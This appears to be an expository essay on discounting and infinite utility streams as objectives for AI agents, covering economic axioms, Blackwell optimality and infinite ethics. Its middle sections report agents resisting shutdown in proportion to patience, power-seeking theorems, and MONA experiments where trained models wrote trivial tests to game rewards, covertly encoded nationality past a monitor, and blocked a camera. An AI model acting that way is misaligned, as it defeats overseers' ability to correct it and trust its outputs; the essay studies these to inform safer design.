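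The theorem of Bleichrodt and colleagues covers any collection of streams that includes all those that eventually become constant. On such a collection, preferences follow a discounted sum with a continuous, non-constant u if and only if they meet seven conditions:

- The agent's ranking is complete and transitive.
- The first period matters.
- The ranking is continuous among streams that become constant by a given date.
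- Every stream in the collection is exactly as good as some constant stream.
- A strict preference between a stream and a constant one survives if the stream's tail is replaced, late enough, by that constant (tail robustness).
- The ranking satisfies initial-tradeoff independence.
- The ranking satisfies stationarity.

The discount factor is then unique, and u is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

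In the proof, initial-tradeoff independence ensures that trade-offs between the first two periods do not depend on later periods, and stationarity extends this to every pair of neighbouring periods. A standard theorem on additive utility then shows that the ranking can be represented by a sum with one function for each period. Stationarity also requires that shifting streams by one period leave the preferences between them unchanged, so each period's function is the previous one multiplied by the same number γ.

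It remains to show that γ is less than 1. Let R be the value of receiving the same thing every period forever, and u the utility of receiving it once. The endless stream is one period followed by the same stream delayed by a period, so R = u + γR. If γ were 1, u would have to be 0 for everything, and the agent would care about nothing. If γ were greater than 1, R would equal u/(1 − γ), which falls as u rises. Tail robustness rules out such an agent, which Bleichrodt and colleagues compare to someone who prefers cake to bread for any finite number of days but bread to cake for an endless number of days.

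### What the discount factor does in an agent

The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which engineers call the effective horizon. A discounted agent that receives a reward of 1 per step forever gets the same score as an undiscounted agent that receives 1 per step for 1/(1 − γ) steps and then nothing.

| γ | Effective horizon, in steps | Delay at which a reward loses half its weight | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
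|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 steps | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 steps | about 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 steps | about 0.37 |

Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, the 100 steps within the horizon carry about 63 percent of the total weight, and it takes 459 steps to reach 99 percent. The horizon's duration depends on the length of a step. A factor of 0.99 per second gives a horizon of less than two minutes, while 0.99 per day gives more than three months.

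If no reward exceeds R, total discounted utility cannot exceed R/(1 − γ), or 100R at γ = 0.99. Even after a million steps of maximum reward, the best possible future is still worth 100R to the agent, measured from that moment. Discounting therefore limits how much an agent can gain from any decision, but the reward it has already collected never reduces its incentive to seek more.

Total discounted reward has no ceiling if one-period reward has no upper limit. A large enough reward can make up for any delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward of about 23,000 that arrives 1,000 steps from now counts as much as a reward of 1 today. If rewards grow by just over 1 percent per step at this discount factor, the total is infinite.

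Bleichrodt and colleagues show that this was a hidden problem in Koopmans's own analysis. He wanted a utility function on all streams whose values fill an unbroken interval. If u had no upper limit, some streams would have infinite discounted sums, and all of these would rank above every stream with a finite sum. The finite-sum group would have no best stream, because one can always improve a stream's first period slightly, and the infinite-sum group would have no worst stream, because one can always make some period slightly worse. The two groups would then split the interval with neither containing the point of division, which is impossible, so u must be bounded even without the fifth postulate. Bleichrodt and colleagues avoid this by excluding streams with infinite sums. A designer can do the same only if the environment never offers such a stream.

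### A goal within reach that the agent never reaches

Discounting can also change how an agent handles an ordinary task that has an end. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot on a line of positions from 0 to 5. It starts at position 0, and its goal is position 5. Each step moves it one position left or right, and a step from position x costs x + 1. A step left from position 0 costs 1 and leaves the robot where it is. When it reaches the goal, it stops and incurs no further cost.

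Walking straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Staying at position 0 costs 1 per step forever, so its undiscounted cost is infinite. With a discount factor of 0.9, the walk costs 1 + 1.8 + 2.43 + 2.92 + 3.28, or about 11.43, while staying costs 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the optimal policy is to stay. The robot faces the same choice at the next step and stays again, so it never reaches the goal. If it had started at position 2, it would have walked to the goal, because the remaining steps cost 10.65 and turning back costs 12.9.

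In this example, the robot stays put whenever the discount factor is below about 0.916. Georgiev and colleagues prove that in any planning problem with a reachable goal and a loop that avoids it, some choice of costs and discount factor makes the optimal policy repeat the loop forever and never reach the goal.

A more patient agent would avoid the trap, since for any fixed set of positive costs, a discount factor close enough to 1 makes the goal worth reaching. If the smallest step cost is 1 and the walk costs 15, any factor above 1 − 1/15, or about 0.933, is enough. But the designer has to know these costs before choosing the factor, and an agent in an open environment will meet tasks whose costs nobody has worked out. For such tasks, Georgiev and colleagues prefer to drop discounting and let costs stop at the goal, which keeps the total finite without distorting it but works only if the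 task can end.

### Why other discount curves make an agent change its plans

People often violate stationarity. Economists model this with hyperbolic discounting, in which weights fall steeply at first and more slowly later. Suppose an agent weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + 2t). One apple today is worth 1 and two apples tomorrow are worth 2/3, so the agent takes the one apple. But one apple in 30 days is worth 1/61 and two apples in 31 days are worth 2/63, so it plans to wait for the two. When day 30 arrives, the delays have shrunk to 0 and 1, and the agent takes the single apple even though it has learned nothing new.

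To avoid such reversals, the relative weight of two neighbouring dates must stay the same as both come closer. The weight at delay t + 1 must therefore always be the same multiple, γ, of the weight at delay t, which gives weights of 1, γ, γ² and so on. This is geometric discounting, the only rule based on delay that never makes an agent abandon a plan without new information. An agent with any other rule has a reason to restrict its own later choices, for example by locking away the single apple before day 30.

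An agent can use other weights if it attaches them to fixed dates instead of to delays. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) allow any list of non-negative weights with a finite sum in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. If step t has a weight of 1/t², the relative importance of steps 30 and 31 never changes, so the agent sticks to its plans, but it becomes more patient over time. At step 100, the total weight of all future steps is about 100 times that of the current step, and at step 10,000 it is about 10,000 times. The agent's effective horizon is therefore about as long as the time it has already run, so a designer who tests it early on sees a less patient agent than the one that later runs.

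*Varying Time Preference* finds no ethical case for hyperbolic discounting by a planner who acts on behalf of society. The fact that people often discount this way is a weak reason to build it into a machine, where it adds a conflict between the agent's present and future choices.

### Patience, power and shutdown

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step while it runs and 0 after someone switches it off. If it is due to be switched off before the next step, it stands to lose γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ) in discounted future reward. To stay on, the agent would give up nothing if γ is 0, as much as 9 units of current reward if γ is 0.9, 99 units if γ is 0.99, and 999 units if γ is 0.999.

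The sign of the rewards matters as much as the agent's patience. If every step brings −1, the same agent would give up the same amounts of reward to get itself switched off. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier research on such "suicidal" agents. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the behavior of a discounted agent that is certain to run forever. But if shutdown is possible, the added constant can turn an agent that seeks shutdown into one that resists it.

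Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) asked in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* how common resistance to shutdown is when the rewards weren't chosen with shutdown in mind. In a toy version, an agent can either switch itself off or enter a hallway and then stay forever in one of three rooms. Each of the five states, including "off", gets a reward drawn at random from the same distribution. If γ is 0, the agent compares only the rewards for "off" and the hallway, and switches itself off half the time. If γ is close to 1, the hallway's reward hardly matters, and the agent switches itself off only if "off" has a higher reward than all three rooms, which happens one time in four. With 99 rooms, it happens one time in a hundred.

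Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind using symmetries of the environment. For most reward functions, a very patient optimal agent steers towards the part of the environment that offers more long-run outcomes, and shutdown offers only one. "Most" here is a count of possible reward functions, but training does not pick a reward function at random. The theorems also concern perfectly optimal agents. They are better evidence about what patient optimisation favours than about how often any trained system will resist shutdown.

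Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) starts from an agent's preferences instead of random rewards. It proves three theorems showing that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up, as with γ/(1 − γ) above. Patience also makes an agent useful for long projects, so a designer can't simply reduce it.

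Under Thornley's own proposal, the agent would rank runs of the same length but have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one. This would not change how patient the agent is. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents in small grid environments with a reward that shrinks each time an agent repeats a run length, rather than with delay. The agents learned to pursue their goal well within each length while choosing between lengths at random.

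Becker and Boyd report that in economic growth models where each household has a constant discount factor, the most patient household ends up owning all the capital, while the others spend their wages servicing their debts. Frank Ramsey conjectured this in 1928. Even a small difference in discount factors eventually produces this result. If AI systems with different discount factors invested on their own account, the same mechanism would favour the most patient of them, though the models assume fixed preferences and well-functioning markets.

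### Training with a horizon of one step

A designer could set γ to 0 in training and have a human or another model supply the foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. At each step the agent maximises only the immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, passes later rewards back to earlier actions.

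Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a trick that would raise its reward at a later step, but it may still gain by misleading the overseer about the current one.

Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward of up to 1 for valid and correct tests, and up to 1 more for the share of them its code passed. The reward did not measure whether the tests covered the whole problem. Over ten training runs per method, ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its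 code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA received exactly the same feedback as in ordinary training, and it earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that the right answer matched the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time and nationality 100 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In five runs per method, both kinds of agent kept the penalty below 0.002 out of 1, but the ordinary agent scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, making identical finances sound worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers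 changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not.

These tasks had only two steps, so they compare a horizon of one with a horizon of two. The third experiment tested a wider range of horizons in a small grid world. An agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. The agent could collect the reward twice by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, it pushed in one box as intended. With longer horizons, it blocked the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval score, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to finish the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

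The result depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment with the outcome when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The agent again learned to covertly include nationality in the summary, because the fixed copy responded to it. Setting γ to 0 therefore does not help if actual later outcomes affect the reward by another route.

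The method also prevents an agent from learning long plans unless their steps look good to the overseer, so the agent would probably never find a move like AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert Go players. It does not prevent single-step tricks, such as writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Short-sighted training also does not guarantee a short-sighted model, because the model may have acquired aims elsewhere that this training does not reward. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for future systems whose plans people cannot evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

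### The ethics of time preference

Ramsey built his 1928 theory of saving without discounting. He called valuing later enjoyments less "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. Roy Harrod later called pure time preference a polite expression for rapacity. The objection is that a person's welfare doesn't matter less because it comes later. If benefits lose 1 percent of their weight each year, a benefit to one person now counts for more than the same benefit to 23,000 people in a thousand years. An adversary or a careless planner can exploit this by pushing harms far enough into the future.

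One defence of discounting is that a planner with an endless horizon has no choice. A participant in the discussions published as *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* summarised Koopmans as finding that, without a positive discount rate, there is no utility function to maximise over an unlimited future. But that is as much a reason to accept an incomplete ranking as to discount, since the lack of a convenient formula does not make later people less important.

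Fonseca replies on more ethical grounds, arguing that without discounting, a planner could justify destroying one generation for tiny gains that last forever. This is true of overtaking, which lets a permanent gain of any size outweigh any finite loss. Discounting allows the sacrifice only if the gain is large enough. At γ = 0.99, a permanent gain of g per period, starting next period, is worth 99g today, so it justifies a loss of 1 only if g is greater than about 0.01. Fonseca also claims that if every generation counts equally, no single generation counts at all. This goes too far, since overtaking treats generations equally and still ranks a stream higher when any one of them gains.

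People who reject pure time preference can still accept a discount rate that reflects the chance that future people will never exist. The Stern Review on climate change used 0.1 percent a year for this reason in 2006. At that rate, welfare a thousand years away keeps about 37 percent of its weight, compared with 0.004 percent at a rate of 1 percent. A planner who justified the 1 percent rate by extinction risk would have to believe that humanity has about a 63 percent chance of dying out within a century.

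If the risk is uncertain, the weights are no longer geometric. Suppose the chance of an end in each period is either 10 percent or 1 percent, with equal probability. The probability of surviving the first period is 0.945, and the probability of surviving the second, given survival of the first, is about 0.947. This conditional probability keeps rising towards 0.99 in later periods, because survival is evidence that the risk is low. The agent becomes more patient as it learns, but it doesn't reverse its plans, because it expected to revise its estimate this way if it survived.

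A fixed discount factor γ cannot represent a risk that the agent's actions affect. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which an agent can take a reward of 1 safely, or a reward of 2 with a one-half chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. The weights on successive rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe reward is worth 1. Always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3, because each successive reward is halved once for delay and again for risk. If a designer instead built the risk into the discounting of both options, the safe policy would be worth 1/3 and the risky one still 2/3. The agent would then choose the action that may end everything, because its objective applies the same risk to both actions.

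## Overtaking and long-run average criteria

Unlike discounting, overtaking satisfies finite anonymity, but it does not assign numerical scores as discounting does. The long-run average satisfies finite anonymity and assigns scores, but only by violating strong Pareto.

### Comparing running totals

Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker introduced overtaking in 1965, and David Gale proposed the closely related catching-up criterion in 1967. In von Weizsäcker's version, as Jonsson and Voorneveld state it, one stream is at least as good as another if its running total is never behind from some date on, and better if the reverse is not also true. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) uses a stricter version, in which the better stream must be ahead at every date from some point on.

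The catching-up criterion ignores gaps that shrink to zero. It ranks a stream at least as good as another if, for any positive amount, the stream's running total eventually stays no more than that amount behind the other's. For example, the stream 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … is always ahead of the same stream delayed by one period, 0, 1/2, 1/4, …, but its lead after n periods is only 1/2ⁿ. The overtaking criterion ranks the undelayed stream higher, while the catching-up criterion ranks the two equally because both add up to 1.

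Basu and Mitra gave axioms for rankings of this kind in 2007. They kept strong Pareto and finite anonymity and added a condition on comparing gains: if two streams differ in only finitely many periods, adding the same list of amounts to both doesn't change their order. Finite anonymity makes 1, 0, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 0, … equally good. Adding 4, 2, 2, 2, … to both shows that 5, 2, 2, 2, … and 4, 3, 2, 2, … are equally good too. The same argument works for any amount, so moving an amount from one period to another leaves a stream equally good. One can therefore move all the differences between two such streams into a single period and rank them by strong Pareto.

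The three axioms therefore rank one stream at least as high as another if, by some date, its running total is at least as large and it is no worse in any later period. Anyone who accepts the axioms must choose B (0, then 2 forever) over A (10, then 1 forever), because B's total eventually equals A's and B is higher in every later period. Szpilrajn's lemma also allows complete rankings that put A first, but these must violate the condition on comparing gains.

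### Pairs that running totals cannot rank

Let C be the stream 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and D the stream 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …. The period-by-period differences are 1, −2, 2, −2, 2, …, so C's cumulative lead alternates between 1 and −1 forever, and neither overtaking nor catching up ranks the pair.

C and D are unranked rather than tied, because if they were tied, any improvement to C would put it ahead. Raising C's first entry from 1 to 1.5 only makes its lead alternate between 1.5 and −0.5, so the pair remains unranked.

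Jonsson and Voorneveld's criterion does rank C and D as tied here. It compares options by how the difference between their discounted scores behaves as the discount factor γ approaches 1. C's discounted lead over D is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.053 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99, and shrinks to zero. With the extra 0.5, C ranks above D.

Their main argument for this criterion concerns delay. Suppose we postpone the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … by one period and fill the gap with an amount c that makes the delay harmless. By stationarity, a second delay with c is also harmless, which gives c, c, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. This stream differs from the original only in its first two periods, so 2c must equal 1, and the right compensation is 1/2, the stream's average.

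The criterion can fail to rank streams that have no long-run average. Jonsson and Voorneveld use a stream of 0s and 1s whose stretches of 0s begin at dates 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on (the factorials), where a stretch that begins at date n lasts n periods. Postpone this stream by one period and put 0.9 in the empty first period. As γ approaches 1, the original's discounted lead over the postponed stream keeps swinging between −0.15 and 0.1, so the criterion cannot rank the two. Any explicit rule that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity must leave some pairs of streams unranked.

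### Dependence on the order of events

The streams 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … contain the same values in a different order. The first stream's lead in cumulative total alternates between 1 and 0, so it is never behind, and von Weizsäcker's version ranks it higher. Finite anonymity allows this because it covers only finitely many swaps.

*Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom 2011) uses a hotel with infinitely many rooms to show why comparing running totals might be troubling. In one case the guests' welfare, by room number, is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …, and in the other it is 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …. Comparing running totals favours the first case. But the guests could get from one case to the other by changing rooms, with everyone exactly as happy as before.

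Strong Pareto, however, gives the same ranking as overtaking, because no room is worse in the first case and infinitely many are better. Anyone who wants a ranking that no rearrangement can change must therefore give up strong Pareto as well as overtaking. Ord makes a similar point about delay. Putting a 0 in front of 1, 2, 3, … gives 0, 1, 2, 3, …, and so does subtracting 1 from every period. If subtracting 1 from every period is bad, then so is the delay.

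How much this matters depends on what the entries stand for. An AI's time steps come in an order, and preferring 1, 0, 1, 0, … to 0, 1, 0, 1, … only means that the AI would rather get each reward one step sooner. If the entries stand for people, it is harder to justify counting them in one order rather than another.

### The long-run average

The long-run average of a stream is the limit of its running total divided by the number of periods. It is 1 for A and 2 for B. If the average exists, the discounted score multiplied by 1 − γ approaches it as γ approaches 1. This is an 1880 result of Georg Frobenius, restated by Nakamura (2025) in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*. At γ = 0.99, A scores 109 and B scores 198, and multiplying by 1 − γ gives 1.09 and 1.98.

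No finite stretch affects the long-run average, so a million 0s followed by 1 forever has the same average as 1 from the start. Even infinitely many gains can leave the average unchanged if they become rare enough. A stream with 1 at every square-numbered date (1, 4, 9, 16, …) and 0 at all others contains about √n ones in the first n periods, so its average shrinks to zero.

For an agent with a long-run average objective, starting work tomorrow is always as good as starting today, but if the agent postpones forever, its average is 0.

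Nakamura accepts this insensitivity in exchange for completeness and continuity, which he considers ethically appealing and not merely technical. Instead of strong Pareto, he requires only that a stream be better if every period improves by at least some fixed amount. Together with finite anonymity, continuity and some weak conditions on adding streams and on time horizons, this requirement implies ranking streams by their long-run average wherever it exists. The average may not exist even if utility is bounded in every period. For example, the running average of Jonsson and Voorneveld's factorial stream keeps swinging between 1/2 and 1. The axioms allow more than one way to extend the ranking to all bounded streams, and in general they set only an upper and a lower limit on a stream's value.

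### Blackwell optimality

In reinforcement learning, the long-run average reward of a policy is its "gain". Researchers commonly approximate it by setting a discount factor close to 1, according to *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021). The gain reflects only the steady state that a policy settles into, so two policies with the same gain can earn very different rewards on the way there. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) explains that researchers added a further measure, the "bias", for this reason. The bias is the total amount by which rewards exceed or fall short of the gain. The stream with a million 0s has a gain of 1 and a bias of −1,000,000, while 1 forever has the same gain and a bias of 0. Dewanto and Gallagher's algorithm optimises the gain, then uses the bias to choose among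 policies with equal gain.

Streams can still tie on both gain and bias. For example, 2, 0, 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, … both have a gain of 1 and a bias of 0. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) describes an endless series of finer tests. Each test reverses the sign of the previous bias, uses the result as the rewards, and computes a new bias. A policy that is optimal at every level is Blackwell optimal.

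David Blackwell's own 1962 definition is simpler. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some critical factor less than 1. If A and B are the only options, choosing B is Blackwell optimal, with a critical factor of 10/11. For the robot that stays at position 0 when it discounts too heavily, walking to the goal is Blackwell optimal, with a critical factor of about 0.916.

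As *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) recounts, Blackwell proved that such a policy always exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite. It is then enough to consider policies that always take the same action in the same state, and there are finitely many of these. The discounted scores of any two such policies, as functions of γ, either coincide or cross only finitely often. Above the last crossing, the ranking of the policies doesn't change, so the policy that is best there stays best as γ approaches 1. Arthur Veinott later showed that the series of finer tests can stop at a level equal to the number of states.

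The table shows which stream of each pair the different criteria favour, with overtaking in von Weizsäcker's version.

| Pair | Overtaking | Limit of discounting | Long-run average | Better for every γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 1, 1, 1, … and B: 0, 2, 2, 2, … | B | B | B | B |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | tie | 1, 1, 1, 1, … |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | tie | 1, 0, 1, 0, … |
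| C: 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, … and D: 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … | unranked | tie | tie | C |
| 2, 0, 1, 1, … and 0, 2, 1, 1, … | tie | tie | tie | 2, 0, 1, 1, … |

The last row shows that Blackwell's test violates finite anonymity. When two streams have equal totals, it ranks the one with the earlier reward higher, though timing never outweighs a difference in totals.

Under the overtaking criterion, even a small decision problem can have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent will end up alternating forever between a state with reward 0 and a state with reward 2. At the start, it can take a reward of 1 and enter at the state with reward 0, or take nothing and enter at the state with reward 2. The first option yields 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, … and the second yields 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. The first option's lead in total reward alternates between 1 and −1, so neither option is at least as good as the other. A variant called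 average overtaking uses the long-run average of this lead, which is 0, so both options are optimal. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (2017) gives two sets of axioms that lead to this variant and shows that an optimal policy exists within the class of policies it studies.

Blackwell's result has two limits that matter for an open-ended agent. First, the critical factor depends on the environment. If B's gain over A in each later period were 0.001 instead of 1, the critical factor would rise to about 0.9999. Whatever factor below 1 a designer picks in advance, in some environments the agent will turn down a permanent improvement that a Blackwell-optimal policy would take. Second, the proof needs finitely many states and actions.

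### When no policy is optimal

Wyeth and Hutter give an example with only two actions but no repeating states. An agent can wait or act at each step, and only its first act earns anything. If it first acts at step t, the reward is 1 − 1/t, so acting at step 2 earns 0.5 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting forever earns nothing. Without discounting, acting one step later than planned would always earn more, so no policy is optimal.

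Bounding utility does not help, because every reward in this example is already below 1. The problem is that the agent's reward rises toward 1 the longer it waits to act, but drops to 0 if it never acts.

Wyeth and Hutter exclude such drops with a continuity condition on overall utility. For any endless history, the best and worst utilities among all possible continuations of its first n steps must both approach the utility of the history itself as n grows. This means that events far enough in the future can make almost no difference. The history of endless waiting violates the condition, since a utility of almost 1 is still possible after any number of steps. If there are finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, the condition guarantees that an optimal policy exists.

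Discounting bounded rewards satisfies the condition. In this example, a discounted agent waits as long as t² is less than 1/(1 − γ), so it acts at step 4 if γ is 0.9 and at step 32 if γ is 0.999. The best step grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so no single policy is optimal for every γ close to 1, and no Blackwell-optimal policy exists either. The long-run average is even less useful, because one reward never changes it. Every policy scores 0, so all of them are optimal, including waiting forever.

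A designer who rejects discounting can have the agent accept a policy that is good enough. Acting at step 100 comes within 0.01 of a value that no policy reaches. But the agent has to commit to that step. If it reconsiders at every step and asks only whether waiting one more would be better, it will wait forever and get the worst possible result.

### Infinite worlds with no natural order

The criteria so far add up value in order of time, but an objective that counts the welfare of everyone in the universe may have no such order. According to Bostrom, recent cosmological evidence suggests that the universe is probably infinite, in which case it almost certainly contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. The totals of good and bad are then both infinite. A person can change only a finite amount, which leaves an infinite total the same. If the value of an act depends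 on the total value of the world, it makes no difference whether one feeds the starving or commits genocide. Bostrom calls this problem infinitarian paralysis.

Averages don't solve the problem, because finite changes don't affect them either. The problem remains even though the universe may be finite, because any positive probability of an infinite world makes the expected amounts of good and bad infinite for every act.

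Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a rule for comparing worlds that have the same locations, such as people or places, even if the locations have no order. One world is better than another if every finite set of locations can be enlarged to a finite set on which that world has the higher total. It must also keep the higher total after any further finite enlargement. By this rule, B is still better than A if the entries are people instead of periods, because any finite group that includes the person with 10 in A and more than ten others has a higher total in B. But the rule cannot compare 3, 2, 3, 2, … with 4, 0, 4, 0, …, because one can always add enough people from the odd-numbered places to put the second world ahead. Vallentyne and Kagan's stronger rule ranks the first world higher, but it applies only if the locations have a natural order.

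Another response is to count only the effects of one's own actions, which are finite if nothing travels faster than light and the reachable region is finite. This would suit an AI system whose designers want it to ignore distant galaxies. Bostrom objects that a reasonable agent must give some probability to current physics being wrong and to the agent's actions affecting infinitely many people. The expected value of those actions' effects is then undefined, so the paralysis returns.

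Bostrom considers hyperreal numbers the most powerful remedy among those that only change how values are added up. The hyperreals extend the ordinary numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones, and they obey the same rules of arithmetic. An endless sequence of ordinary numbers can define a hyperreal, so a stream's running totals can define its value. The stream 1, 1, 1, … has running totals 1, 2, 3, …, which define an infinite number called ω. A is then worth ω + 9 and B is worth 2ω − 2. Changing the value of a single period by one unit changes the stream's total value by exactly 1, so finite effects count again.

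Unlike overtaking, this method can evaluate gambles. For example, an agent might choose between A for certain and a gamble that gives B with probability p and otherwise 0 forever. The gamble is worth p(2ω − 2). At p = 0.5 that is ω − 1, which is less than A's value of ω + 9, so A is better. At p = 0.51 the gamble is better, because its extra 0.02ω is more than any finite number.

Comparing two hyperreals requires a collection of "large" sets of dates, called a free ultrafilter, which has the same properties as the decisive sets in Lauwers's family of rankings. This causes difficulty when two sequences keep overtaking each other, because different ultrafilters can rank them differently. Bostrom's example compares a stream of zeros with 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, …, whose running totals are 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, …. Depending on the ultrafilter, the second stream is better than the zeros, worse or equally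 good. The difference between the answers can be infinite. Ord calculates that 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is worth either ω/2 + 1/2 or −ω/2.

Ord's solution is to accept only the verdicts on which all ultrafilters agree. These verdicts rank streams exactly as his version of overtaking does, so the pairs that overtaking can't rank remain unranked. However, many practical choices are unaffected. If an agent can add 7 units to one term of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, the sum increases by exactly 7 on every ultrafilter, even though the sum itself is indeterminate.

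The method also needs a starting point in space. Bostrom suggests adding up value in a growing sphere around the agent who makes the decision. But on an endless line of places with the values …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, counting outwards from the place worth −1 gives totals of −1, −3, −5, …, while counting from the place worth 1 gives 1, 3, 5, …. Two agents with the same objective could therefore disagree about whether the world is infinitely good or infinitely bad, just because they stand two places apart.

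### Acting without a complete ranking

An agent that follows the overtaking criterion, or only the rankings that hold under every ultrafilter, will sometimes face options it cannot rank. The easiest fix is to treat them as equally good, but this makes its judgments inconsistent. C would be as good as D, and D as good as C with an extra 0.5 in the first period, although the improved C is plainly better than the original.

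Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have complete objectives. The argument comes from population ethics rather than endless streams. It starts with a small population of very happy people. Making them slightly happier and adding many people with lives barely worth living should not make the world worse. If the added group is large enough, giving everyone the same low welfare, slightly above that of the added people, should not make it worse either. Raising everyone's welfare a little is an improvement. The result is a huge population with lives barely worth living. But many people judge the original population to be at least as good as this one. The four judgments therefore form a cycle, and no complete ranking can satisfy them all.

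Eckersley suggests two ways to build the conflict into the objective. The first is to leave some pairs unranked, as overtaking does. At least two of the judgments in the circle must then become uncertain. If only one did, the others would imply, by transitivity, the reverse of the original judgment.

The other way is to give the agent probabilities for which of two outcomes is better, for instance 70 percent for one and 30 percent for the other. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgments, so their probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. At least one judgment therefore has a violation probability of at least 25 percent, or at least 1/n for a circle of n judgments.

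When such an agent cannot decide between options, Eckersley suggests it could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or do research to break the tie, but concedes that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing is still a choice, since a system that allocates doctors' time, one of Eckersley's examples, also decides who gets treated when it waits. Asking a human is sensible when one is available, but Eckersley notes that human supervisors will run into the same conflicts when they make a series of pairwise choices.

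Probabilities give the agent more information than "unranked" does, but it can still go in a circle. If the four judgments each have a 75 percent chance of being right, an agent that always moves to the option more likely to be better will go from the small happy population through each change to the huge one and then back to the start. An agent that picks whatever is most likely to be best would also accept a 49 percent chance of disaster for a 51 percent chance of a slight improvement. To avoid that, it would need to know how much better one outcome is than another, which an ordering does not provide.

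Eckersley also conjectures that uncertainty would make powerful agents safer. Agents certain of an open-ended objective would almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives would do so only if those others were a probable threat to a wide range of objectives. Eckersley proves neither conjecture, and the exception weakens the second considerably, because a person who can switch an agent off threatens nearly everything it might turn out to value. If control over resources is useful under every ranking the agent considers possible, being unsure which ranking is right gives it no reason to leave that control to others. Turner and colleagues' theorems suggest that this is common among patient agents, since most reward functions favour keeping options open. Uncertainty is more likely to help if the agent believes that people know something about the right ranking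 that it does not, because it then has a reason to let them correct it.

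## Why expected utility breaks down without an upper limit

If overall utility has no upper limit, an agent that maximises expected utility can face gambles that have no finite expected utility, even when every possible history ends after finitely many steps.

### The St Petersburg gamble

In the St Petersburg gamble, which Daniel Bernoulli analysed in 1738, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if heads comes on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The chance of winning 2ⁿ is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has no limit. If the prizes are units of utility, an agent that maximises expected utility will give up any sure amount to play. If it gives up a sure million, it ends up worse off unless the first 19 flips all land tails, which happens about once in 524,000 tries.

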